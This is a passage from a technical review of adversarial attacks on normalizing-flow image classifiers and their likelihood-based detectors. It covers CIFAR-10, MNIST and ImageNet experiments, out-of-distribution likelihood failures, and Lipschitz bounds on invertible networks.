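The detection-aware version of the boundary attack treats a rejected image as a failure and starts from a genuine image of the target class. It produced an undetected adversarial example within the budget in 100% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 0% on MNIST. The basic boundary attack, which may pass through images that the test would reject, sometimes fooled the MNIST classifier.

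A later measurement suggests why the test catches CW so easily. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, added random noise of at most one brightness step to CIFAR-10 images, and Glow's average score rose from 3.39 to 4.21 bits per dimension. The average noisy image would therefore have failed the threshold of 4.0 used by Fetaya and colleagues. If the noise was uniform, its L2 length was about 32/255, almost exactly their attack budget. The two Glow models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the test responds to faint graininess rather than to a mismatch between an image and its predicted label. If so, a perturbation that changes the label without adding grain could pass.

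### When a label-only attack beats a gradient attack

The boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, while CW, which also uses the weights, went undetected on at most 6%. CW therefore failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least 94% of the images. The 6% figure mainly reflects the attack's limits and is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

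*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this pattern, black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones, among five signs of masked gradients. The others are:

- One-step attacks outperform iterative ones.
- Attacks without any limit on distortion fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

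These signs are only warnings. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the five signs. An attack that averaged the gradient over the noise still broke it. Passing all five checks would therefore not show that a flow classifier is robust.

Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby images in random directions. It left the network 51% accurate, against 47% under PGD, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. A gap that small gives little reason to distrust the gradients. The gap on the CIFAR-10 flows is hundreds of times larger.

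It is less clear whether the flows' gradients are misleading or whether CW made poor use of good ones. Gradients through a density model can be useful, since PGD defeated the PixelCNN test completely, although with a budget that allows more than thirteen times the L2 length. The detection-aware CW attack has a harder task. It has to keep the change small, raise the wrong class by a few nats and limit a penalty that is zero below the threshold but can jump by thousands of nats when a little grain appears, so one term can easily outweigh the others.

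Xia and colleagues found that PGD also tended to get stuck when used only to raise the negative log-likelihood, which supports the explanation of weak optimisation. In a flow like Glow, the log-likelihood is a sum of parts, one for each group of values that the network sets aside early and one for the values that reach the end. Xia and colleagues reweighted these parts at every step, giving more weight to those that had just grown most. With changes of at most one brightness step, this raised Glow's negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 to 7.62 bits per dimension, against 6.60 for plain PGD. For Real NVP the gain was slight, from 6.82 to 6.91.

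Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They advise trying several ways of optimising the same loss, because a decision-based or score-based search sometimes works better when the loss is hard to differentiate.

### What lies between two classes

The boundary attack starts at a genuine image of another class and moves towards the original, so it needs a route on which the model accepts every image. Fetaya and colleagues looked for such routes directly. They took pairs of images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and blended them:

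x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx₁, with α between 0 and 1

For 1,487 MNIST pairs, the likelihood dropped steeply away from the two real digits, and both class probabilities fell quickly. Each path was sampled at 100 values of α, and only 0.5% of the paths had all 100 blends pass the test.

On CIFAR-10 they used 1,179 pairs, and 100% of the blended images passed. The blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one to the other. (Fetaya and colleagues set the 100% beside the 78.6% of real test images that pass. The contrast is partly an effect of selection, since a path whose blends all pass must begin and end at images that the model accepts.)

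On CIFAR-10, the density does not drop between the classes, so an attacker can move an image across the decision boundary without triggering the likelihood test. Izmailov and colleagues had expected the boundary to run through regions where real images are rare.

A short calculation (not in the paper) shows why a blend of two photographs can look more probable than either of them. If a model treats images as draws from one Gaussian in D dimensions, the average of two independent draws has the same mean but half the variance, so it lies closer to the centre. Its expected log-density is higher by D/4 nats, or about 0.36 bits per dimension. Blending two photographs likewise reduces contrast and fine detail. MNIST digits are far from Gaussian because nearly all their pixels are black or white, and a blend of two digits contains half-grey strokes that almost never appear in the training images.

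Fetaya and colleagues attributed the contrast to how much of an image's variation depends on its class. Most MNIST pixels are easy to predict once the digit is known, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat does not determine the cat's position, its pose or the background. To test this explanation, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images, blurred to different degrees. This made the images much harder to model, though the digits were still just as easy to read.

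| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the blends behaved as they did on CIFAR-10, and the density no longer fell between one digit and another, although the classifier was 98% accurate. The backgrounds account for roughly 2,500 of the 3,250 nats per image, so changes in the digit make little difference to the total. This is good evidence that neither poor classification nor colour photographs as such cause the failure.

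The experiment on these digits used blends, not attacks, so it does not settle how the attacks would fare. The blends explain how the boundary attack avoids detection as it moves toward the original image, but not why adversarial examples lie so close to the originals. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in L2 distance, if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the budget of 33/255 is less than 1% of that distance. The final distance is short because the decision boundary runs close to real images.

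Fetaya and colleagues also observed that even when the model classifies an image correctly, the image's density under a wrong class is often high enough to pass the test. Conditioning the test on the predicted class would therefore add little protection.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong dataset

A flow can also assign high density to images unrelated to its training data. The researchers who proposed the hybrid with a linear head had reported this a year earlier in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), where they trained Glow on one dataset and used it to score the test images of another.

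| Glow trained on | Own test images, bits per dimension | Foreign test images, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, by about 2,300 nats per image. The whole distribution of scores shifted, so a few outliers cannot explain the difference. Single-colour images received even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove it.

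In the change-of-variables formula, house numbers have somewhat lower latent density than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their log-determinant is higher by more than enough to give them a higher likelihood overall. The determinant can't be the only cause, because house numbers still had a higher likelihood when the researchers rebuilt Glow so that the determinant was the same for every image.

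They then approximated the gap between the two datasets with a second-order expansion around their common mean:

average log p(foreign) − average log p(own) ≈ ½ tr[H(Σ_foreign − Σ_own)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and the Σs are the covariances of the datasets. Near a peak of the density, H is negative in every direction, so a different dataset with the same mean and less variance gets a higher likelihood. SVHN has about the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance. Blended photographs get higher likelihoods for the same reason. The expansion describes the density only near one point, but for the constant-determinant flow it predicts the right sign for any parameter values.

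The effect runs in one direction only, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. The later hybrid paper tested its reject rule on photographs in this favourable direction, training the model on SVHN and using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Its good result does not carry over to a model trained on CIFAR-10 and shown SVHN images.

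Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the problem arises because flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose transformations from images to latent codes that are not specific to the training set. By changing the coupling layers, they made the flow learn more about the content of the images and improved detection. They also found that properties that help a flow generate sharp images can make it worse at detection, so a better likelihood score does not indicate how well the test will work.

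### Attacks on the likelihood itself

A likelihood test can fail by accepting attacked images or by rejecting genuine ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi studied attacks on the likelihood score itself. Working without class labels, they either lowered the likelihood of ordinary images or raised that of nonsense ones.

They began with linear flows, for which the best attack has a formula. A linear flow with a Gaussian latent code fits one Gaussian to the images. Let vᵢ be the distance of an image from the mean along the i-th principal direction, and sᵢ² the variance of the data in that direction. The L2 perturbation that lowers the likelihood most has components

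δᵢ = vᵢ / (c·sᵢ² − 1)

where the constant c is large enough to keep every denominator positive and is chosen so that the perturbation has length ε. The denominator is smallest where the data vary least, so the attack concentrates on those directions. For an image at the mean, the attack moves entirely along the direction of least variance and lowers the log-density by ε²/(2s²), where s is the standard deviation in that direction. If s is 0.01, a step of 0.05 costs 12.5 nats. When all directions have equal variance, the best attack simply pushes the image straight away from the mean.

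The same setting shows what adversarial training does to a density model. With equal variances, training on attacked images leaves the mean alone and inflates the variance. If the variance grows by a factor r, an attack lowers the log-likelihood by only 1/r as much as before, but the average log-likelihood of ordinary images in n dimensions drops by

(n/2)(ln r + 1/r − 1)

For n = 3,072, doubling the variance halves the effect of an attack and lowers the log-likelihood by about 297 nats, or 0.14 bits per dimension. The defence fails against a universal perturbation, a single δ added to every image. Training on images that have all been shifted by δ shifts the mean but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the attacker can add the same δ again with the same effect.

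For deep flows, Pope and colleagues ran PGD on the log-likelihood. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with a mixture of clean and attacked images in equal parts, which they call hybrid adversarial training. (The name has nothing to do with hybrid models.) These are the scores of Glow on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension:

| Training | No attack | 1 brightness step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
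|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid adversarial | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

A change of one brightness step, too small to notice, moves an ordinary photograph far beyond the thresholds that Fetaya and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues used. An attacker could therefore make a classifier with a likelihood test reject almost any image. The last figure in the row for ordinary training is only a rough order of magnitude, because Glow's scores became unstable under changes of eight steps or more. The smaller values are more reliable, because Xia and colleagues later measured 6.6 and 14.1 bits for one and two steps. They also attacked a residual flow, whose score rose from 3.12 to 5.62 bits at one step.

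Real NVP was vulnerable too. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its score rose from 2.9 bits to 14.3 after 10 steps of PGD and to 24.9 after 50 steps with the same budget. The attack was evidently far from finished after 10 steps, which is another reason to distrust short gradient attacks on flows.

The opposite attack starts from an image of uniform random noise and raises its likelihood. Pope and colleagues used changes of up to eight brightness steps to bring one such image to 4.2 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, which is in the range of real photographs, though it still looked like noise to a person.

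Hybrid adversarial training removes most of the first problem, but it worsens the likelihood of clean images by 0.2 bits and may make misclassified images harder to detect. The likelihood test detects ordinary CW attacks because small pixel changes sharply reduce the likelihood, and this method trains the flow to give slightly altered images a normal likelihood. A classifier trained this way would reject fewer genuine images that someone had tampered with, but it would probably also accept more adversarial examples. Pope and colleagues did not attach a classifier, so they did not test this trade-off.

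### Later detectors and the attacks they face

Detectors had a poor record before anyone tried flows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed a tailored attack for each of ten detection methods. Under these attacks, five gave no additional robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The flow experiments show the same split between a simple dataset, MNIST, and a harder one, CIFAR-10.

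Tramèr and colleagues later attacked Li and colleagues' generative classifiers and the detector that compares an image's class probabilities with the average for its predicted class. They used L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The classifiers compute each class's score as a sum of four terms, but only the term that predicts the label differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets, and the detector caught only 20% of attacked images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

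An attack that added the detector's statistic to its loss failed, and the statistic was slow to compute. A second attack altered the original image until the classifier's internal features matched those of an unmodified image from another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier and detector simultaneously in 100% of cases, because any statistic computed from matching features also looks normal.

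A flow partly resists this method. Its latent code determines the image, so an attacker cannot reproduce another photograph's whole code without reproducing the photograph. But the likelihood test checks only log p(x), so an attacker just has to keep that value in range while changing the class scores.

Attackers can also use flows. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes a black-box attack that models its perturbed images with a flow trained beforehand on clean data, to keep their distribution close to that of ordinary images. Three published detectors mostly missed these images. The attack fits the weakness seen in the Glow experiments, where the test detected grain but missed image-like changes.

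Some later results are more encouraging. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, added an attention mechanism to a flow and reported that it reliably detects outliers, including adversarial attacks, without training on any outliers. *FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous flow to turn attacked images back into clean ones before classification, and includes a preliminary trial of the same flow as a detector. That trial assumes the attacker does not know about the flow. Success against such an attacker is weak evidence of security, because PixelCNN detection fell from 99.7% to zero when the attacker knew about the test.

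Out-of-distribution data also remains a problem. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow to detect artificial queries that try to copy an intrusion-detection system for energy networks. It cites the SVHN and CIFAR-10 result as a reason to calibrate, for each model and dataset, whether high or low likelihood is suspicious. In its own application, low likelihood works as the sign of an artificial query.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, avoided fine pixel detail by fitting a small flow to the features of an existing classifier. It separated ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures with a score of 98.2%, where guessing scores 50%, and beat the previous best by 7.8 points. This is a clear improvement for foreign images, but the method loses a protection against deliberate attack because its latent code no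 longer determines the image. If an attacker can match the features of a genuine photograph, as Tramèr and colleagues did, the flow receives the same input for both images and returns the same density.

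## What more generative weight buys under attack on ImageNet

To learn whether the generative weight affects robustness, researchers have to train one network at several weights and attack every copy in the same way. Mackowiak and colleagues did this in 2020 and published the work at the CVPR conference in 2021. They used ImageNet images in 1,000 classes at 224 × 224 pixels, so each image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image.

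More generative weight made the flow harder to fool. The largest weight roughly doubled the average change that the attack made to an image, but it left accuracy about ten percentage points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50 and stopped none of the standard attacks.

### An invertible counterpart of ResNet-50

The flow copies ResNet-50 wherever invertibility allows. It has the same number of blocks at each resolution, but uses affine coupling blocks instead of residual blocks. ResNet-50 discards information when it shrinks its feature maps early on and when it averages each final map into a single number. The flow replaces the early shrinking with a wavelet transform, which keeps the local differences as well as the averages, and the final averaging with a cosine transform, which turns each 7 × 7 map into its average and 48 other numbers. The 3,072 final maps therefore give 150,528 outputs,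 the same as the number of inputs.

Storing a full latent mean for every class would take about 150 million parameters, more than the rest of the network. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore learned the 3,072 averages separately for each class and built the remaining entries from 128 vectors that all classes share. The model has 77.5 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50, and uses about twice as much computation per image.

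They trained seven versions, from β = 1, which has the largest generative weight, to β = ∞, the label-only flow.

The density term also changed how much of an image strongly influences the network's features. Mackowiak and colleagues measured each pixel's influence on the features at the centre of the final maps. For β up to 4, the region of strong influence was only 64 pixels wide, about what repeated halving of resolution would produce without any spatial convolutions. At higher β, the region was wider and closer to that of an ordinary ResNet. They suggest that local detail may matter more than long-range structure for estimating the likelihood.

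Ardizzone and colleagues had seen a related effect when they generated CIFAR-10 images class by class. Their flow produced only textures for frogs, and they inferred that it recognised frogs by texture alone. Both results count against the hope that a generative classifier checks whether an image contains the object's parts.

### The attack

Mackowiak and colleagues chose 200 test images at random and gave each a random target class, which stayed the same for all models. They then ran a targeted CW attack with the class term

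max(maxₖ lₖ − lₜ, −κ)

Here t is the target class, k runs over all other classes, and lₖ is log p(x′|k) for a flow or the ordinary class score for the ResNet. The class term stops falling once the target leads by κ, which is 0.01, 1 or infinity. With κ = ∞ the attack never reaches the required lead, so it keeps moving the image further from the original to increase confidence in the target class.

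The detection-aware versions add a detection term to the objective:

d · (m − log p(x′))²

where m is the median log-density of the training images and d is 66 or 1,000. The term penalises deviations in both directions because the likelihood test is two-sided.

The perturbation in the table below is the distance between a pixel's original and altered colour, averaged over all pixels, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1. A value of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness steps. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the test ranks a random attacked image as more unusual than a random genuine one. A score of 50 is no better than chance. These are the results at the lowest margin, κ = 0.01:

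| β | Accuracy | Perturbation, standard attack | Perturbation, d = 1,000 | Detection score, standard attack | Detection score, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 0.016 | 0.031 | 91.7 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 0.014 | 0.019 | 77.3 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.012 | 0.016 | 49.9 | 35.6 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 0.009 | 0.013 | 65.0 | 37.6 |
| 16 | 75.5% | 0.008 | 0.010 | 72.7 | 50.4 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 77.6 | 64.9 |
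| ∞ | 76.3% | 0.007 | 0.009 | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 0.008 | – | – | – |

The standard attack reached its target class on all 200 images for every model in the table. The detection-aware attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

### The price of a larger perturbation

Attacks needed about twice as large a perturbation against the β = 1 flow as against the ResNet, and 2.3 times as large as against the label-only flow. Mackowiak and colleagues say the factor of two agrees with what Li and colleagues found on a simplified version of CIFAR-10.

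Accuracy falls more for each gain in perturbation as the generative weight grows. Moving from the label-only flow to β = 4 raises the perturbation from 0.007 to 0.012, more than half of the total gain, and lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. Moving from β = 4 to β = 1 raises the perturbation by another 0.004 and lowers accuracy by a further 6.4 points. β = 4 gives the best trade-off between accuracy and perturbation, but at that setting the likelihood test is no better than chance at detection.

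Even the largest mean perturbation in the standard attack, 0.016, is only about four brightness steps per pixel, compared with two for the ResNet. Mackowiak and colleagues describe the noise at the two lower margins as hard to see. Having to double the change would therefore do little to hinder an attacker who wants a photograph to look normal.

### Confident mistakes

At κ = 0.01, the attack requires the target class to lead the runner-up by only 0.01 in log-probability. If it found the smallest possible change, the model's confidence in the wrong label would be at most 50.25%. The average confidence was 61% for the label-only flow and 67% for the ResNet, but almost 100% for the flows at β = 1 and β = 2.

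Mackowiak and colleagues found that as the attack reduces the size of the perturbation, the image moves into a region where the model is even more confident in the wrong class. They concluded that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable than discriminative ones when judged by uncertainty under attack.

An attack at this margin makes the β = 1 flow look more certain than usual and the ResNet less certain. The average entropy of the predicted probabilities fell from 1.92 on genuine images to 0 on attacked ones for the flow, but rose from 1.02 to 1.84 for the ResNet. The flow would therefore mislead a user who watched for uncertain predictions.

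The high confidence also means that the attack did not find the smallest perturbation. The target class leads by far more than 0.01 on the attacked image and normally trails on the original. Since the lead changes continuously along the straight line between the two images, it must equal 0.01 somewhere on that line, at an image closer to the original that still fools the classifier. The figures of 0.016 and 0.014 are thus upper bounds on the perturbation an attacker needs, and the true advantage over the ResNet could be well below a factor of two. The attacks on the other models also overshot, but by much less.

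The optimiser's coarse steps may be part of the reason. With its initial learning rate of 0.01, one early step can change a mid-grey input value by about 0.005, while the whole attack on the label-only flow changes a typical value by about 0.004. The results at κ = 1 also hint at imprecision. Any image that meets a margin of 1 also meets a margin of 0.01, so the smaller margin can never require a larger change. Yet the average for β = 1 was 0.016 at the smaller margin and 0.015 at the larger one. (The published figure for the ResNet at κ = 1 is 0.08, probably a misprint for 0.008, since even the unlimited margin gave only 0.056.)

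### What the unlimited margin measures

With κ = ∞, the average perturbation was 0.180 for β = 1, 0.052 for the label-only flow and 0.056 for the ResNet. This looks like a threefold gain in robustness, but the objective suggests another reading. When the class term never switches off, the attack settles where it balances the distance term:

2(x′ − x) = c · ∇(lₜ − lₖ)

where k is the runner-up and the gradient is with respect to the attacked image. The equation holds for all input values that have not reached pure black or white. So the length of the perturbation is proportional to the steepness of the target's lead at that point. A larger perturbation here means that the classifier's scores respond more strongly to pixel changes, which is a sign of sensitivity.

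The decision boundary can be distant even when the lead is steep, provided the target class starts far behind. These figures therefore do not contradict the results at the small margin, but they should not count as further evidence of robustness.

Detection was nearly perfect at this margin for every flow except β = 16, which scored 72.7. With equal covariances, one class's lead over another is linear in the latent code, so it keeps growing as the code moves past the target mean and out of the region where real images lie. An attacker has little reason to go that far, since any lead changes the label.

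### Detection does not improve steadily

The detection score drops from 91.7 at β = 1 to chance at β = 4, climbs back to 77.6 at β = 32 and falls again for the label-only flow. If a better density model always made a better detector, the score would fall steadily as β rises. A one-sided version of the test gives almost the same pattern, so the two-sided design is not the cause. With 200 attacked images, sampling error is about two points for a score near 50, which is too little to explain the pattern. However, each setting was a single trained network, and another training run might have given different scores.

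The density score does not predict detection either. The flow at β = 32 is a far worse density model than the flow at β = 2, yet it detects the standard attack equally well. Under the strongest detection-aware attack it does much better, scoring 64.9 against 36.8. Mackowiak and colleagues do not explain why detection recovers at high β.

A score below 50, as at β = 2, 4 and 8, means that the attacked images look more typical than genuine ones, so a user who relied on the test would be more inclined to trust the attacked images. This can happen because the attack pulls every image towards the median density, while genuine images spread out on both sides of it.

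Only the β = 1 flow keeps a high detection score against an attacker who knows about the test, but its score of 75.3 offers limited protection. If the unusualness scores of genuine and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold rejects 5% of genuine images, a detection score of 75.3 corresponds to catching about 25% of attacked images, compared with about 62% for a score of 91.7. A larger d might also weaken detection further. Raising d from 66 to 1,000 lowered the score from 85.5 to 75.3, and Mackowiak and colleagues did not report results for larger values.

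### How lower contrast hides the noise

The detection-aware attacks produced images with uniformly lower contrast than the originals. To explain this, Mackowiak and colleagues cited the finding in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that low-contrast images receive unusually high likelihoods. The noise that changes the label lowers the image's likelihood, and reducing the contrast raises it again, so the image as a whole looks typical.

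A simple Gaussian model of images, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Reducing an image's contrast by 5% moves it 5% closer to the mean in every direction. With 150,528 dimensions, that raises the log-density by about 7,300 nats on average, or 0.07 bits per dimension. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, each pixel changes by roughly 0.02, which is similar to the extra perturbation that the detection-aware attack needed at β = 1. A slight fading of the whole photograph is hard to notice without the original for comparison.

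The tests on corrupted images support this explanation. Mackowiak and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity, and ran the likelihood test on the results. At β = 1, the detection score was 95.3 for Gaussian noise and 97.0 for reduced contrast. The test detects each change easily on its own, presumably because one makes the density too low and the other too high. An attacker who combines them in the right proportion can cancel their effects on log p(x), the only quantity the test uses.

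More generative weight did not help the classifier label the corrupted images correctly. The mean corruption error (lower is better) was 98.5 at β = 1, 83.4 for the label-only flow and 78.2 for the ResNet. It did improve detection, with an average score over all corruptions of 67.9 at β = 1, 73.6 at β = 2 and 44.2 for the label-only flow. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore called β = 2 the most robust setting. It is also one of the settings at which the detection-aware attack made altered images look more typical than genuine ones.

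### The Jacobian prediction

Nalisnick and colleagues had predicted the opposite trend because the density term rewards large derivatives. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* went further, suggesting that flows free to maximise the Jacobian term "will not learn robust representations". On ImageNet, the label-only flow was the easiest to fool, though by that reasoning it should have been the hardest. The perturbation needed to fool the model never fell as the generative weight rose.

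This is the most direct evidence against the prediction, since all seven flows share one architecture and training procedure. But it is weaker than it appears, because the attack overshot most at β = 1 and β = 2, where the measured perturbations were largest. The comparison between β = 4 and the label-only flow is somewhat more reliable, though the attack still left the β = 4 model, which has the greater generative weight, more confident than necessary, at 96% compared with 61% for the label-only flow.

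The results at the unlimited margin give some support to the idea that the density term encourages large derivatives. They indicate that class scores are steeper in flows with more generative weight, at least at heavily altered images. But steeper scores do not necessarily mean lower robustness, because the attack's difficulty also depends on how far behind the target class starts.

The direction of the trend matches the information bottleneck view, but the experiment does not test whether the extra resistance comes from filtering out irrelevant detail, and no one has shown that it does.

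### What the attack leaves open

The usual CW procedure searches for a constant c for each image. Mackowiak and colleagues fixed it at 10 for all models, the lowest value at which every attack succeeded, so the model that was hardest to fool determined the constant for the rest. In principle, a constant larger than necessary does not change the smallest successful perturbation, but it makes the class term steeper and the optimiser more likely to overshoot.

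All the attacks Mackowiak and colleagues ran also used gradients. On CIFAR-10, a boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, had succeeded against flows where the detection-aware CW attack nearly always failed, so the detection scores at β = 1 still need to be tested with a boundary attack.

Random targets make the task harder than it would be for an attacker who accepts any wrong label and can choose the closest class. In these flows, similar classes have latent means that lie close together, and the model has a built-in uncertainty of about 20% between a tabby cat and a tiger cat. Attacks with random targets are therefore little guide to how small a change would move an image into the closest class.

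The models also differ in accuracy before any attack, which further complicates the comparison. At the measured error rates, the β = 1 flow would mislabel about 65 of 200 unattacked images and the ResNet about 45, a gap of ten percentage points. The paper does not say whether the attacked images were ones that each model had classified correctly. An average perturbation also does not show how many images a model still labels correctly when an attacker may change them by a given amount. The flow might overtake the ResNet at some perturbation budget, but the published averages do not show whether it does or at what budget.

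Current work on ImageNet reports accuracy under attacks of a fixed maximum size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, evaluates classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per input value. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, rely on adversarial training.

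An attack that changed every value by the full 4/255 would score about 0.027 on Mackowiak and colleagues' scale, well above the 0.016 that sufficed on average at β = 1. The two budgets restrict different things, since a CW attack can change a few pixels by more than 4/255, but the comparison suggests that the flow would keep little accuracy on the standard benchmark. Mackowiak and colleagues did not present it as a competitive defence, and in the published paper they concluded that it "does not fully prevent adversarial attacks".

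### A later test of the released model

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these attacks or a stronger attack on the same flows. Independent researchers have tested the released β = 1 model at least once, but without gradient-based attacks. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) compared it with other classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*.

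| Test images | Flow at β = 1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 51.1% | 91.9% |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 40.9% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 14.6% | 45.5% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 4.0% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to mislead classifiers | 3.2% | 2.0% |

The flow's result on ordinary ImageNet images is hard to reconcile with the original 67.3%. Choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, and the ResNet's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 91.9%, but the flow's fell by 16 points. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, but that usually adds only a few points. The two evaluations may have prepared the images differently, and Chen, Inouye and Gao do not discuss the mismatch. If the lower figure is right, the larger generative weight reduces accuracy by much more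 than ten points.

The flow's small lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is not evidence of robustness. The dataset consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and the flow scored below ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101.

A new attack on the flow would take little computation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* points out that the computation required limits full ImageNet evaluations of diffusion-based generative classifiers. In the comparison by Chen, Inouye and Gao, such a classifier needed about 30,000 times as much computation per image as the flow, even in its less demanding setting. The flow's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware to attack a ResNet could run the missing boundary attack and the fixed-budget test.

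## Whether invertibility and bounded sensitivity protect the classifier

On ImageNet, invertibility alone gave the label-only flow no visible protection. But the flow's coupling blocks put no fixed limit on how much the network can amplify a change in the image. Invertible residual networks do have such a limit, and Behrmann and colleagues, who designed them, thought it "plausible" that the limit would help with adversarial robustness.

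Invertibility and bounded sensitivity are separate properties. An invertible network preserves all the information in an image. Bounded sensitivity means that similar images get similar latent codes. Multiplying every pixel value by a million is invertible but extremely sensitive to small changes in the image. A network that outputs the same code for every image is completely insensitive to such changes, but it discards all the information in the image.

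### How far residual blocks can stretch

The Lipschitz constant of a network f, written Lip(f), is the largest factor by which f can increase the distance between two inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove two rules that together bound it for a whole network:

Lip(f₁ + f₂) ≤ Lip(f₁) + Lip(f₂)

Lip(f₂ ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(f₂) · Lip(f₁)

The first covers sums and the second covers applying one function after another. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. Copying x has a constant of 1, so by the first rule the block stretches distances by at most 1 + L. It also shrinks them to no less than 1 − L of their length, because g can cancel at most a share L of the difference between two inputs. By the second rule, a stack of N blocks satisfies

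(1 − L)ᴺ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)ᴺ ‖x − x′‖

Behrmann and colleagues control L with a coefficient c, and their CIFAR-10 classifier has 54 blocks. If L equals c, the blocks together can stretch distances by up to 1.9⁵⁴ ≈ 10¹⁵ when c = 0.9, the loosest setting they tested, and by up to 1.1⁵⁴ ≈ 170 when c = 0.1.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic. The coefficient c limits how much each of the three convolutions inside g can stretch distances, and the activation functions between them do not stretch distances, so L is at most about c³.

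| c | Largest stretch if L = c | Largest stretch if L = c³ | Largest stretch of the inverse if L = c³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹² | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁹ | 580 | 1,350 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

(The paper's appendix gives 39 blocks instead of 54. At c = 0.9, that still allows a stretch of about 2 × 10⁹ with L = c³.)

The value of 1.06 leaves out the ActNorm layers, which rescale each channel before every block and have no limit on their scales. Blocks that change distances by only 6% in total would add little to a linear map, yet networks trained at c = 0.1 classify CIFAR-10 much better than linear classifiers usually do. The ActNorm layers probably supply much of the extra stretching these networks need. If so, the true bound is considerably larger than 1.06.

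### From a limit to a certificate

A known Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for each image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state it for class scores Fⱼ with a joint Lipschitz constant K. If y is the predicted class, no L2 change shorter than

(F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} Fⱼ(x)) / (√2 · K)

can change the label. This certificate takes a single forward pass to compute. It guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

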